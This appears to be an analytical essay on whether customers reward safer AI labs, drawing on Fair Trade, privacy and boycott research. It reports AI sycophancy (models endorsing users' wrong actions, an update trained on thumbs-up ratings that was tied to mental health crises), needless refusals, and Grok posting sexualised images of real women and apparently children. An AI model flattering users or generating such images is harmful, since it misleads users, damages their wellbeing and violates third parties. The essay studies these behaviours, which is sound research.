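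Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2022), in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior*, report that in the original experiment the harmless product made up 44% and 48% of sales in two Swiss studies and 16% in China. Every other purchase made a third party lose 60 points, although preventing that loss would have cost only 10. Many people did pay to protect a stranger, but third parties still lost an average of about 32 points per purchase in Switzerland and 50 in China.

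The 2022 study repeated the same market at one university in each country, and some groups also spent eight minutes discussing online whether it was appropriate to trade the harmful product.

| Discussion before trading | Harmless share, Switzerland | Harmless share, China |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone, before learning their roles | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone, knowing their roles | 87% | 49% |
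| Buyers and sellers, without third parties | 92% | 37% |

Discussion seems to have worked partly by convincing people that others cared too. But in a later experiment in the same paper, where the harm was a smaller charity donation, discussion had no average effect when people could opt out. Public debate about AI labs is optional, and most customers probably take little part in it.

*On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) compared harm to one person with harm divided among many, as it is with many AI risks. Dividing the harm made only a slight difference, according to FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications. Uncertainty is probably a bigger problem for AI. Buyers in these experiments knew which product was harmful, how much harm it did, and that their own purchase would cause it. Someone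 choosing a chatbot knows none of this, so these results may well overstate how much customers would reward safer AI labs.

### Why a caring buyer may do less

Shoppers can have a valid reason to doubt that one purchase makes a difference. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) models buyers who care about the total harm a market does. When one of them buys less, the price falls slightly and other people buy more, which offsets part of the reduction in harm.

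Suppose that each time the price of meat falls by $1, farmers produce 300 kilos less and other customers buy 100 kilos more. Someone gives up 4 kilos. The price falls by one cent, farmers produce 3 kilos less, and other people eat the remaining kilo. In general,

**share of the sacrifice that counts = producers' response ÷ (producers' response + other buyers' response)**

Here that is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%, so a buyer who would pay $2 to prevent the harm from one kilo should pay only $1.50 to give up a kilo. If farmers could not easily change their output and the two responses were swapped, only 25% of the sacrifice would count. The effect persists in a large market because each buyer moves the price less but more people respond. People therefore buy too much even if they all give the harm its full weight.

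Switching between similar products can be even less effective. Imagine that 100 people each want one chatbot subscription. A careful lab has room for 40 customers and a careless lab for 60, and their chatbots are equally good. If a concerned customer moves to the careful lab, its price rises a little and someone who only cares about price moves to the careless one. Each lab ends up with as many customers as before. Kaufmann and colleagues show that something similar can happen without a fixed limit on capacity, when buyers expect everyone else to take whichever product is cheaper. The two products then sell at the same price and the cleaner one gains no advantage. If the products differ enough in the harm they do, another possible outcome is that the cleaner one costs more and some people willingly pay the difference.

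How far this applies to AI depends on how easily labs can expand. A lab that can rent more computing power can serve a new customer without turning another away, so most of the new customer's business will add to its total sales. If computing power is scarce, losing other customers may offset much of that gain.

The model also treats the harm from each product as fixed, whereas people who think customers can make labs safer mainly hope that a careless lab will improve to win customers back. On the other hand, the model may overstate customers' influence by assuming that harm rises and falls with sales, since a lab that loses a few thousand subscribers may still train the same dangerous AI model.

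Kaufmann and colleagues also asked 2,000 American consumers how total consumption would change if they changed their own. About 54% expected the total to change by the same amount, while 38% expected a smaller change or none, often because they thought their own consumption was too small to matter. So the belief that one shopper can't make a difference does not put most people off ethical buying. In a market with a single product, people who overestimate their effect do more good than people who estimate it correctly.

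### How AI assistants compare with coffee

Shoppers could see the Fair Trade label on the bin as they chose. Nothing comparable tells people how safe a frontier lab is when they subscribe to a chatbot, and few are likely to look up the published grades. Advertising could partly replace a label, as it seems to have done for the grocery companies, but it would reward labs for a reputation for being careful, without the independent certification that backed the Fair Trade label.

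Price is less of an obstacle for AI. In 2025 the standard paid plans for ChatGPT and Claude both cost $20 a month in the United States, so switching between them did not raise the subscription fee. The main obstacle is the effort of moving. If chatbot users were as generous as the buyers of French roast, they would accept an extra 8%, or about $19 a year. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would lose more than that in time after one hour of moving saved work and learning a new product.

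For a company that pays by usage and spends $1 million a year, an 8% premium is $80,000, which somebody would have to justify. A review by Andreani and colleagues found that people offer a smaller percentage as the base price rises, according to Ingredients Network, but the review covered food, which is a distant comparison.

Coffee drinkers could also choose between similar products. When the French roast carried the Fair Trade label, sales of an unlabelled extra dark French roast, probably the closest in flavour, fell by about 9%. For simple tasks, such as tidying up an email, several AI assistants are probably similar enough that a small preference for safety could decide which one a customer chooses. For harder work, a customer may have to give up quality to get a safer assistant, and the coffee results are little help in estimating how many would.

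### When a committed minority is enough

Ethics can affect sales even if most customers don't care about it. Meier and colleagues point out that their results could come from a minority who seek out information about how companies behave. Companies compete for customers who might leave, and a few percent of sales can be worth a lot of effort.

Suppose a lab has ten million subscribers and makes a profit of $10 a month on each. If 5% of them would leave unless it took more care, it stands to lose $5 million a month, or 50 cents per subscriber. To keep them, it would be well worth spending $2 million a month on an extra team of testers, but not adding a safeguard that costs $1 a month per subscriber, or $10 million in total. A minority is therefore most effective at winning measures whose cost does not grow with the number of users.

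A coffee company can avoid much of this problem by selling Fair Trade coffee to those who want it and ordinary coffee to everyone else. Many AI safeguards apply to a whole model, so a lab must also consider the customers who dislike them. If the same safeguard made 6% of subscribers leave because the chatbot refused too many requests, the lab would lose more customers than the safeguard kept. The minority must also be hard to replace, since a lab with more demand than computing power could fill their places with people who do not mind.

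Even a minority of customers large enough to make one lab careful may have little effect on other labs. If 10% of coffee drinkers buy Fair Trade, they help the farmers who grow that coffee, whatever everyone else drinks. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use the least careful model that is capable enough to provide it.

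## What people will pay for privacy

Privacy is the closest precedent for AI safety as something customers might pay for. Most people say they care about privacy, but they can rarely see what a website does with their data, whereas coffee drinkers can read a Fair Trade label. For more than twenty years, researchers have compared what people say about privacy with what they accept in exchange for giving it up.

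The main difference between privacy and AI safety is that privacy mostly protects the user, so users have a self-interested reason to pay for it. If people will pay little for their own privacy, they will probably pay even less to protect strangers, unless they think the harm to strangers is much worse.

### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox got its name from a 2007 paper by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. They asked people how willing they would be to disclose 17 pieces of personal information. Some weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked the same people for that information. People disclosed more than they had said they would, and the gap was about the same whether the request came from a bank or a drug company.

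*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) rejects the paradox but describes many of the experiments behind it. In one German experiment, people could buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports that when the prices were equal, participants showed no preference for the more private shop. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes customers will at least choose the safer of two equally good products.

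Solove also describes a survey of Gmail users conducted when Google scanned the content of emails. On average, they rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a version without it. The median among those willing to pay was $15 a year, and 3% of users would pay more than $120 a year.

The best-known experiment took place at MIT, where a project gave more than 3,000 undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin in 2014. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reports that researchers asked for the email addresses of the students' friends and offered some students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

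The students also had to choose a digital wallet to hold the bitcoin, and the wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public. The wallets were listed in random order, which clearly affected which one students chose, and their choices often conflicted with what they had said about privacy. Telling them more about the trade-offs did not help. Reassuring but irrelevant information made them give up privacy more easily, which suggests that safety-washing could work on AI customers too.

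The pizza offer is the closest of these tests to third-party safety, because the students gave away their friends' privacy. It is still very different, since a university researcher who has a student's email address can do that student very little harm.

### Whether it is a paradox

Solove thinks researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from such experiments, because a general attitude to privacy and a particular choice concern different things and cannot contradict each other. People who tell a survey that privacy matters are expressing a general view, which may include the belief that other people should have privacy. When they tell a shop their income, they are judging the risk of giving one fact to one business. The DVD buyers could reasonably expect little harm because the shops had to obey the EU's strict privacy laws, but they might refuse to give their address to a stalker at any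 price.

This is a good defence of the people in the experiments, but it does not help a company that hopes to profit from privacy. A lab profits from a customer's general belief that safety matters only if the customer acts on it when choosing a subscription, and people usually give up privacy in choices like that.

Solove also quotes commentators who used the paradox to argue against regulation. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in 2002 that companies would learn from consumers' behaviour how much privacy to provide. On this view, law is unnecessary because people do not care much about privacy. The argument against regulating AI labs relies on the opposite premise, that people do care about safety. If customers ignored AI safety, a defender of light regulation could switch to Goldman's argument and say that customers had got what they wanted. That reply has some force for the safety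 of users, but none for the safety of third parties.

Solove argues that people do so little to protect their privacy because the task is hopeless. Thousands of organisations hold data about each person, and nobody can work out how they will combine it, so he considers resignation a rational response. He would rather have the law regulate how organisations store, use and pass on data than give people more settings to manage.

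Cofone also thinks people are responding sensibly to uncertainty, and tried to test this against the theory that they give in to temptation. He offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept these private. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same day either way. Cofone reasoned that people who feared temptation would pay to commit to privacy early, and that people who felt uncertain would pay to wait.

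In one group, 17 of 118 people gave up a dollar to wait, and in another, 12 of 120 gave up a dollar to lock in the private voucher. That difference is too small to tell us much. Cofone gives more weight to the 61% who waited when choosing early cost a dollar, compared with 22% when the timing was free. But many of them may have waited just for the extra dollar.

When the timing was free, 93 people chose at once, and 30 of them gave up $2 to keep a fairly trivial fact off a website. So a substantial minority will pay for privacy when the choice is clear and immediate. This simpler result may matter more for AI labs.

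### Gaining privacy and losing it

How much people will pay also depends on whether they think they already have privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that left their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then let them swap for the other card. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it. Only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

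Economists call this an endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they have it. The effect occurs with many goods but seems unusually strong for privacy. Cofone reports that people in this study demanded 5.47 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to get it, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. In a survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, which Solove cites, people would pay $5 a month for privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up.

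If AI customers behave similarly, a lab will gain much less by adding a protection than it would lose by openly removing one. The market would then be better at stopping labs from visibly backsliding than at getting them to improve. A lab might even have a reason not to offer a protection it might later want to withdraw.

### Ratings next to the price

Some shoppers pay more for privacy when they can see how sellers rate on it. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, had people shop online for batteries and a sex toy, using a search engine that showed some of them a privacy rating beside each seller. Those who saw the ratings paid about 60 cents more, on purchases of around $15, to buy from more private sellers. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), an announcement of the journal version,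 presents this as evidence that online shoppers care about more than saving money.

A 60-cent premium on $15 is 4%, half what French roast buyers accepted for Fair Trade coffee. The ratings compared the sellers directly at the moment of purchase, and shoppers did not have to work out for themselves what a policy meant. This may explain why the ratings made a difference when more information in the MIT experiment did not.

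### What AI users say they would pay

The most direct evidence about AI comes from an experiment within Zou's survey of American users. Each person was shown six pairs of imaginary AI plans and could pick one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

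Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options. It gives each plan a score:

**score = a × (no human review) + b × (no sponsored answers) + c × (no training) − d × price**

Each bracket is 1 if the plan has that guarantee and 0 if it does not. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B then depends on the two scores:

**chance of picking A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))**

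Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A higher score makes a plan more likely to be chosen but never certain, because people also have reasons that the model leaves out. Zou finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit people's choices.

A guarantee's dollar value is the price rise that would cancel its appeal. In Zou's results, a guarantee of no human review made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while each extra dollar made them about one point less likely. The guarantee was therefore worth about $11.

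| Guarantee | Value per month | Effect on chance of choosing the plan | Choices it mainly decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the other 38% of choices. For sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24, and that of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed. Zou notes that public debate focuses on training, which users minded least.

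The strong dislike of human review is awkward for third-party safety, because labs' staff sometimes read conversations to investigate suspected misuse.

### Why the dollar figures are probably too high

These are stated preferences, because nobody paid for a plan or received one. Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. A good reason to take that warning seriously is that the values add up in this model, so a plan with all three guarantees would be worth an extra $20.63 a month, slightly more than the full price of a standard ChatGPT or Claude subscription in 2025.

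The price coefficient, d, is the most likely source of exaggeration. If an extra dollar lowers a plan's chance of being chosen by only about one percentage point, roughly four in ten people would choose a plan that cost $10 more than an otherwise identical one, but few would do that with their own money. People tend to give less attention to imaginary prices, which inflates every value because each is a coefficient divided by d. If real customers were twice as sensitive to price as the estimates imply but cared just as much about privacy, avoiding human review would be worth $5.60 a month instead of $11.20.

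The ranking is more reliable than the amounts because the error affects all three guarantees equally. But Zou also left out the choices in which people picked neither plan, so the results exclude anyone put off completely by the price or the data practices.

The Gmail survey gives a rough comparison. Zou's figures are about $36 a year for training and about $134 for human review, whereas only 3% of Gmail users said they would pay more than $120 to stop automated scanning. The Gmail answers were hypothetical too, but Gmail was free, and people may resist paying anything for a service they are used to getting free.

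### Concern without knowledge

More than 80% of respondents in Zou's survey said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. About 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes people's privacy behaviour to a lack of information rather than to their preferences.

People who knew their assistant's training policy used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats or deleting their history. After allowing for concern, age, education and other differences, they used an average of 0.34 more tools out of five. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools. The oldest users were about half as likely as the youngest to know the policy, although both groups were equally concerned.

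Zou's conclusion goes further than this evidence. A four-point rise in concern, from the lowest level to the highest, corresponds to about 0.67 more tools, twice the difference associated with knowledge. The causation may also run the other way, since people who want to protect themselves are more likely to look up the policy. Telling everyone the policy might therefore change behaviour less than the survey suggests. All the factors together explained only 18% of the variation in how many tools people used.

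Even so, customers who do not know a lab's policy cannot reward it for having a good one.

### Bidding for a guarantee

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* is unusual because its 610 participants bid real money for privacy. They played a shopping game for coins worth two cents each. An ordinary basket of products earned them 20 coins, and one personalised by an AI earned 35. Using the AI meant sharing personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

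Participants then bid for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A computer drew a price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the computer's price. The bid decided whether someone bought the label but not what they paid, so the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them.

The label was worth 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, to someone who would not use the AI without it. It was worth less to someone who would use the AI anyway. They had a 30% chance of losing 30 coins, so the label saved them 9 coins on average, plus whatever they would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of a leak. But people who had used the AI bid more, an average of 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) compared with 13.6 for the others.

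The researchers suggest that people paid more readily than in earlier studies partly because the label removed the risk completely, which few real labels can do. The leak also cost people money soon afterwards, and they could easily work out how much. Most real privacy harms are delayed and hard to trace, as are most of the harms that a careful AI lab might prevent.

A comparison group faced the same possible price rise from a random surcharge, with no data leak, and bid about as much to avoid it. The bids therefore mostly show that people will pay to avoid losing money. The supposedly best bid, 15 coins, was also the midpoint of the range, so random bids would have averaged close to it too. People who learned their data had leaked raised their bids by around 3 coins, or 6 to 7 cents, while those who learned they had to pay the surcharge did not, which is better evidence that people valued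 privacy itself.

People also reacted more to vague risks than to known ones. When they knew the chance of a leak, about half used the AI, whether or not their data was at risk. When the chance was vague, use fell from 56% with the random surcharge to 42% when preference data might leak and 34% when the data included age, gender and income. Risks from AI models are even vaguer. But the only alternative in this game was going without the personalised AI, so the result may mean that worried people use AI less rather than switch to a more careful company.

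None of these experiments measured what people would pay for an AI that is safer for others. Zou's guarantees all concerned the user's own conversations, and the label protected only the person who bought it. The $11.20 figure measures what people would pay to keep strangers from reading what they write, so it cannot be used as an estimate of what they would pay to protect others. A researcher could add a guarantee that outside experts had tested whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and measure how much more people would pay for it.

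### Leaving WhatsApp

Many people acted on privacy concerns in January 2021, after WhatsApp, the messaging app owned by Facebook, told its users to accept a new privacy policy by February 8 or lose access. Many took this to mean that Facebook would read their messages. Elon Musk told his followers to use Signal, a rival run by a nonprofit. Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Signal about 18 million times in the week to January 12, up from fewer than 300,000 the week before. Downloads of Telegram, another rival, roughly doubled to about 16 million, while WhatsApp downloads fell by only about a sixth.

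The surge did no visible lasting damage to WhatsApp, which grew from about two billion users in early 2020 to more than three billion by 2025. Telegram grew from 500 million users in January 2021 to a billion in 2025, while Signal stayed far smaller than either. Many people probably kept WhatsApp and added a second app, a practice called multihoming. These totals cannot show how many people stopped using WhatsApp, or how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

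People might leave an AI lab more readily than they left WhatsApp, because a new messaging app is of little use unless your friends move too. But WhatsApp users believed they were about to lose privacy they already had, and the gift-card experiment suggests people react most strongly to that kind of loss. A lab that has always been less careful than its rivals might provoke much less anger.

Many of those who left had also misunderstood the change. It mainly concerned messages to businesses, and WhatsApp still encrypted personal messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. Telegram does not do this for ordinary chats unless users turn it on, so people who moved there to keep the company from reading their messages had chosen an app that was less private in that respect.

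WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May, explained the policy more carefully, and later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it did not withdraw the policy.

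## When customers prefer the less safe product

The experiments on coffee and privacy measured how much extra people would pay for protection. For some kinds of AI safety, that amount may be negative because customers prefer the product without them. This can happen in three ways. Users may enjoy something that is bad for them, such as flattery or emotional dependence on a chatbot. A safeguard may obstruct people with a legitimate purpose, as when a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous. And some users want what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

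A lab can reduce needless refusals by making its safeguards more accurate, so the conflict between safety and sales may shrink as the technology improves. But greater accuracy does not resolve the conflict when customers want flattery or forbidden content.

### How much people like flattery

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

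They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

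But the comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That chatbot would have condemned even someone who had behaved well, so it was not necessarily more honest. The experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that sides against them, and even then their intention to return was only modestly stronger.

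In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to keep talking to. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. In a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a difference few customers would trace to their chatbot.

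More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions. They tested each version on standard questions, then had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

| Version | Correct answers after a user pushed back | Sided with both people in the same conflict | Users' satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) |
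|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | – |
| Default | 60% | 25% | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | 41% | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 9% | 63% | +0.52 |

Users liked the objective version least and the other three about equally. The default model already flattered people a good deal, and more flattery didn't make users like it more. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its honesty. If so, a lab could avoid much of the penalty by teaching its model to disagree more warmly.

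*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a race to flatter users. Its 1,510 participants made decisions such as how to invest or share money, some of them after talking to an ordinary chatbot or an extra-flattering one. People found the extra-flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. The study also tested 102 other models, all of which favoured whatever the user was already inclined to do. If labs were competing on flattery, one would expect models to have become more sycophantic over time, but they had not done so since 2024.

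The study also found less harm than most experts expected. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite inclinations further apart. The ordinary chatbot brought them closer together, apparently because it still gave them useful information. The extra-flattering one had no clear effect.

These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with flattery up to roughly the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. A lab might then lose customers by making its chatbot much more candid, but probably wouldn't gain any by making it more flattering. Approval may level off at a higher degree of flattery for personal troubles than for investment decisions, since people have more reason to want someone on their side. None of these experiments measured whether people paid for a subscription or cancelled one.

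### The rise and removal of GPT-4o

In 2025 OpenAI's customers complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much, and later that it flattered them too little. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's training had rewarded answers partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. A small group of users tried the update before its release and liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reaction when it decided to release the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the trial users were also more likely to come back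 every day.

Once everyone had the update, users mocked it. It told one of them that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI responded quickly and began withdrawing the update on April 28. But customers were objecting to flattery crude enough for them to notice. OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, and kept it as the default for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

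In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning and replaced it with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protest on Reddit by users, some of whom had lost a tool they worked with, while others felt they had lost a source of emotional support. Within three days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it returned for paying customers.

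Complaints continued in September, when OpenAI began switching emotionally sensitive conversations to a more careful model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

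Customers' wishes therefore pushed OpenAI to loosen its product, but it is unclear whether many customers had left. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 700 million at the time of the protest (Platformer) to 800 million in November (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) and a billion in 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann), though growth might have been faster without the change. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but most users were on the free plan and could not choose it.

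Warmth was only one reason for the protest. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied Reddit posts around the release of new models. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points. People complained about losing a companion, but also about worse performance, broken routines and having no choice. Reddit users are probably more technical and more vocal than most customers.

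OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A lab that charges a flat monthly fee has little reason to encourage compulsive use, because a heavy user pays the same as a light one and costs more to serve. Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026, strengthens the incentive to encourage heavy use, since more hours of use mean more chances to show ads.

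### The cost of needless refusals

Even a fairly accurate safeguard can block many more honest users than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot receives a million requests a day on sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others will block 900 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. The customers who sent the harmless requests have a reason to complain, while most of the people the filter protects will never know about it. If the lab cuts the share of harmless requests wrongly stopped to 0.2%, the filter will block only about 2,000 of them and still stop the same 900 dangerous ones.

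People dislike refusals. In 2025 Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals for technical reasons. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, or when the chatbot gave a detailed explanation that fitted the request. Voters seem to accept some refusals as reasonable.

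Labs respond to complaints about overcautious models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said that users had found the previous version "overly cautious or preachy", and that the new one refused fewer harmless requests and lectured less. But irritated users may complain without cancelling. A lab could measure how many leave by loosening a filter for a random half of its users and comparing cancellations between the two groups. Labs are well placed to run such tests but seldom publish the results.

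A lab's model may refuse fewer requests because the lab improved its filter or because it relaxed it, so fewer refusals do not necessarily mean less safety. Customers benefit either way and cannot easily tell which the lab did. Businesses that buy AI have their own reasons to object to refusals and more power to negotiate over them.

### Grok and the customers who got what they wanted

xAI sold Grok partly on its looser rules, and in 2025 gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting for sexual content. At the end of that year, people on X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public. The New York Times estimated in January 2026 that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with roughly 300,000 in the nine days before, and that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center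 for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children over 11 days.

Any loss of customers was too small to stop Grok growing. In February Reuters reported estimates by Apptopia, an app-data company, that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to about 18% in January, compared with about 2% a year earlier. This does not prove that the scandal attracted customers, because Grok was already growing fast and xAI promoted it heavily on X. One month is also too short to show much about how long people stay. The jump in image-making is stronger evidence that many users wanted what a stricter lab would have refused, though some of those images were harmless and some people were only curious.

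Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks. The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations in mid-January, and the European Commission followed later that month. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which the British government criticised for turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Some days later, X announced that Grok on its platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Press coverage and public anger probably contributed along with pressure from regulators, but there is little sign that a loss of subscribers forced the change.

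Women could close their X accounts in protest, but that would not stop anyone from altering their photographs. Lawmakers and investigators can act for people in this position, while a boycott needs customers who are willing to give something up for them.

### When the safer product is also the better one

Grok seems to contradict Daniela Amodei's claim that nobody asks for a less safe product, but the claim is closer to the truth for honesty and reliability. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Of those who used a default chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule. The chatbot tended to give people examples that confirmed their guesses, so a less sycophantic assistant would have been more useful.

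Customers will reward that usefulness only if they notice it, and it can be hard to notice even in office work. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write emails with feedback from the four versions of their model. Users of the objective version added the most words, but the finished emails were no better.

General improvements in quality may matter more to customers than flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again if it ran on the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. Extra flattery had a smaller effect, whether positive or negative. Among the companies Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied, Anthropic had the clearest long-term improvement in opinion on Reddit, and its best-received release owed much of its popularity to a coding tool. A lab with a better model can probably make it somewhat more candid than its rivals'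 models without losing customers.

Safety and quality therefore overlap in factual accuracy, reliability and the parts of user safety whose results customers soon see. They also overlap in some work on keeping AI under control, since a company that lets an AI agent handle its files has good reason to want one that stops when told. They overlap only partly in reducing flattery and emotional dependence, and hardly at all in preventing misuse, since ordinary customers rarely notice a misuse filter until it wrongly refuses them.

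## How long customers punish a company after a scandal

For the market to keep AI labs careful, customers who leave a careless lab must also stay away. Scandals in other industries give a rough idea of how often that happens. The useful measure is durability, the share of the initial change in sales that remains after a stated time, compared with what would have happened anyway:

**durability after t months = percentage gap between expected and actual sales in month t ÷ percentage gap just after the scandal**

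Expected sales are what the company would have sold without the scandal. Suppose that one month after a scandal, a chatbot company has 9 million subscribers when it would otherwise have had 10 million, a gap of 10%. Over the next year, similar companies grow by half, so it should then have 15 million. Although it has grown to 14.1 million, it is still 6% below that, so the durability is 60%.

The lab in the earlier example, which held back a model for testing, needed an average of 16 months of profit from each person who switched to it. If 6.25% of the remaining switchers left every month, the lab would never quite get its money back. At that rate, 46% would remain after a year, so the testing would pay for itself only if more than 46% stayed that long.

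### Why hashtags and downloads mislead

Hashtag use measures how much people talk about a boycott. People can break, without penalty, a pledge to cancel like those made in the QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT in 2026. Downloads of a rival app show that people tried it, but they may have kept the old one too, as many WhatsApp users did in 2021.

In January 2022 the musician Neil Young demanded that Spotify remove his songs because it would not restrict COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast. #DeleteSpotify spread quickly, and Spotify's share price fell 12%. *Rejoinder* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) checked the card payments of 1.56 million Americans and found that the number of paying subscribers kept growing at its earlier rate over the next eight weeks. The angry posts stopped within two weeks. The data did not cover users of the free version, who may have listened less.

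Liaukonytė and colleagues used Spotify's own past growth to estimate what its sales would have been without the scandal. A safer method is to use a comparison group of similar companies or places that the scandal did not affect. If a company's sales fall 8% while the comparison group's fall 3%, the scandal probably accounts for about five percentage points of the drop.

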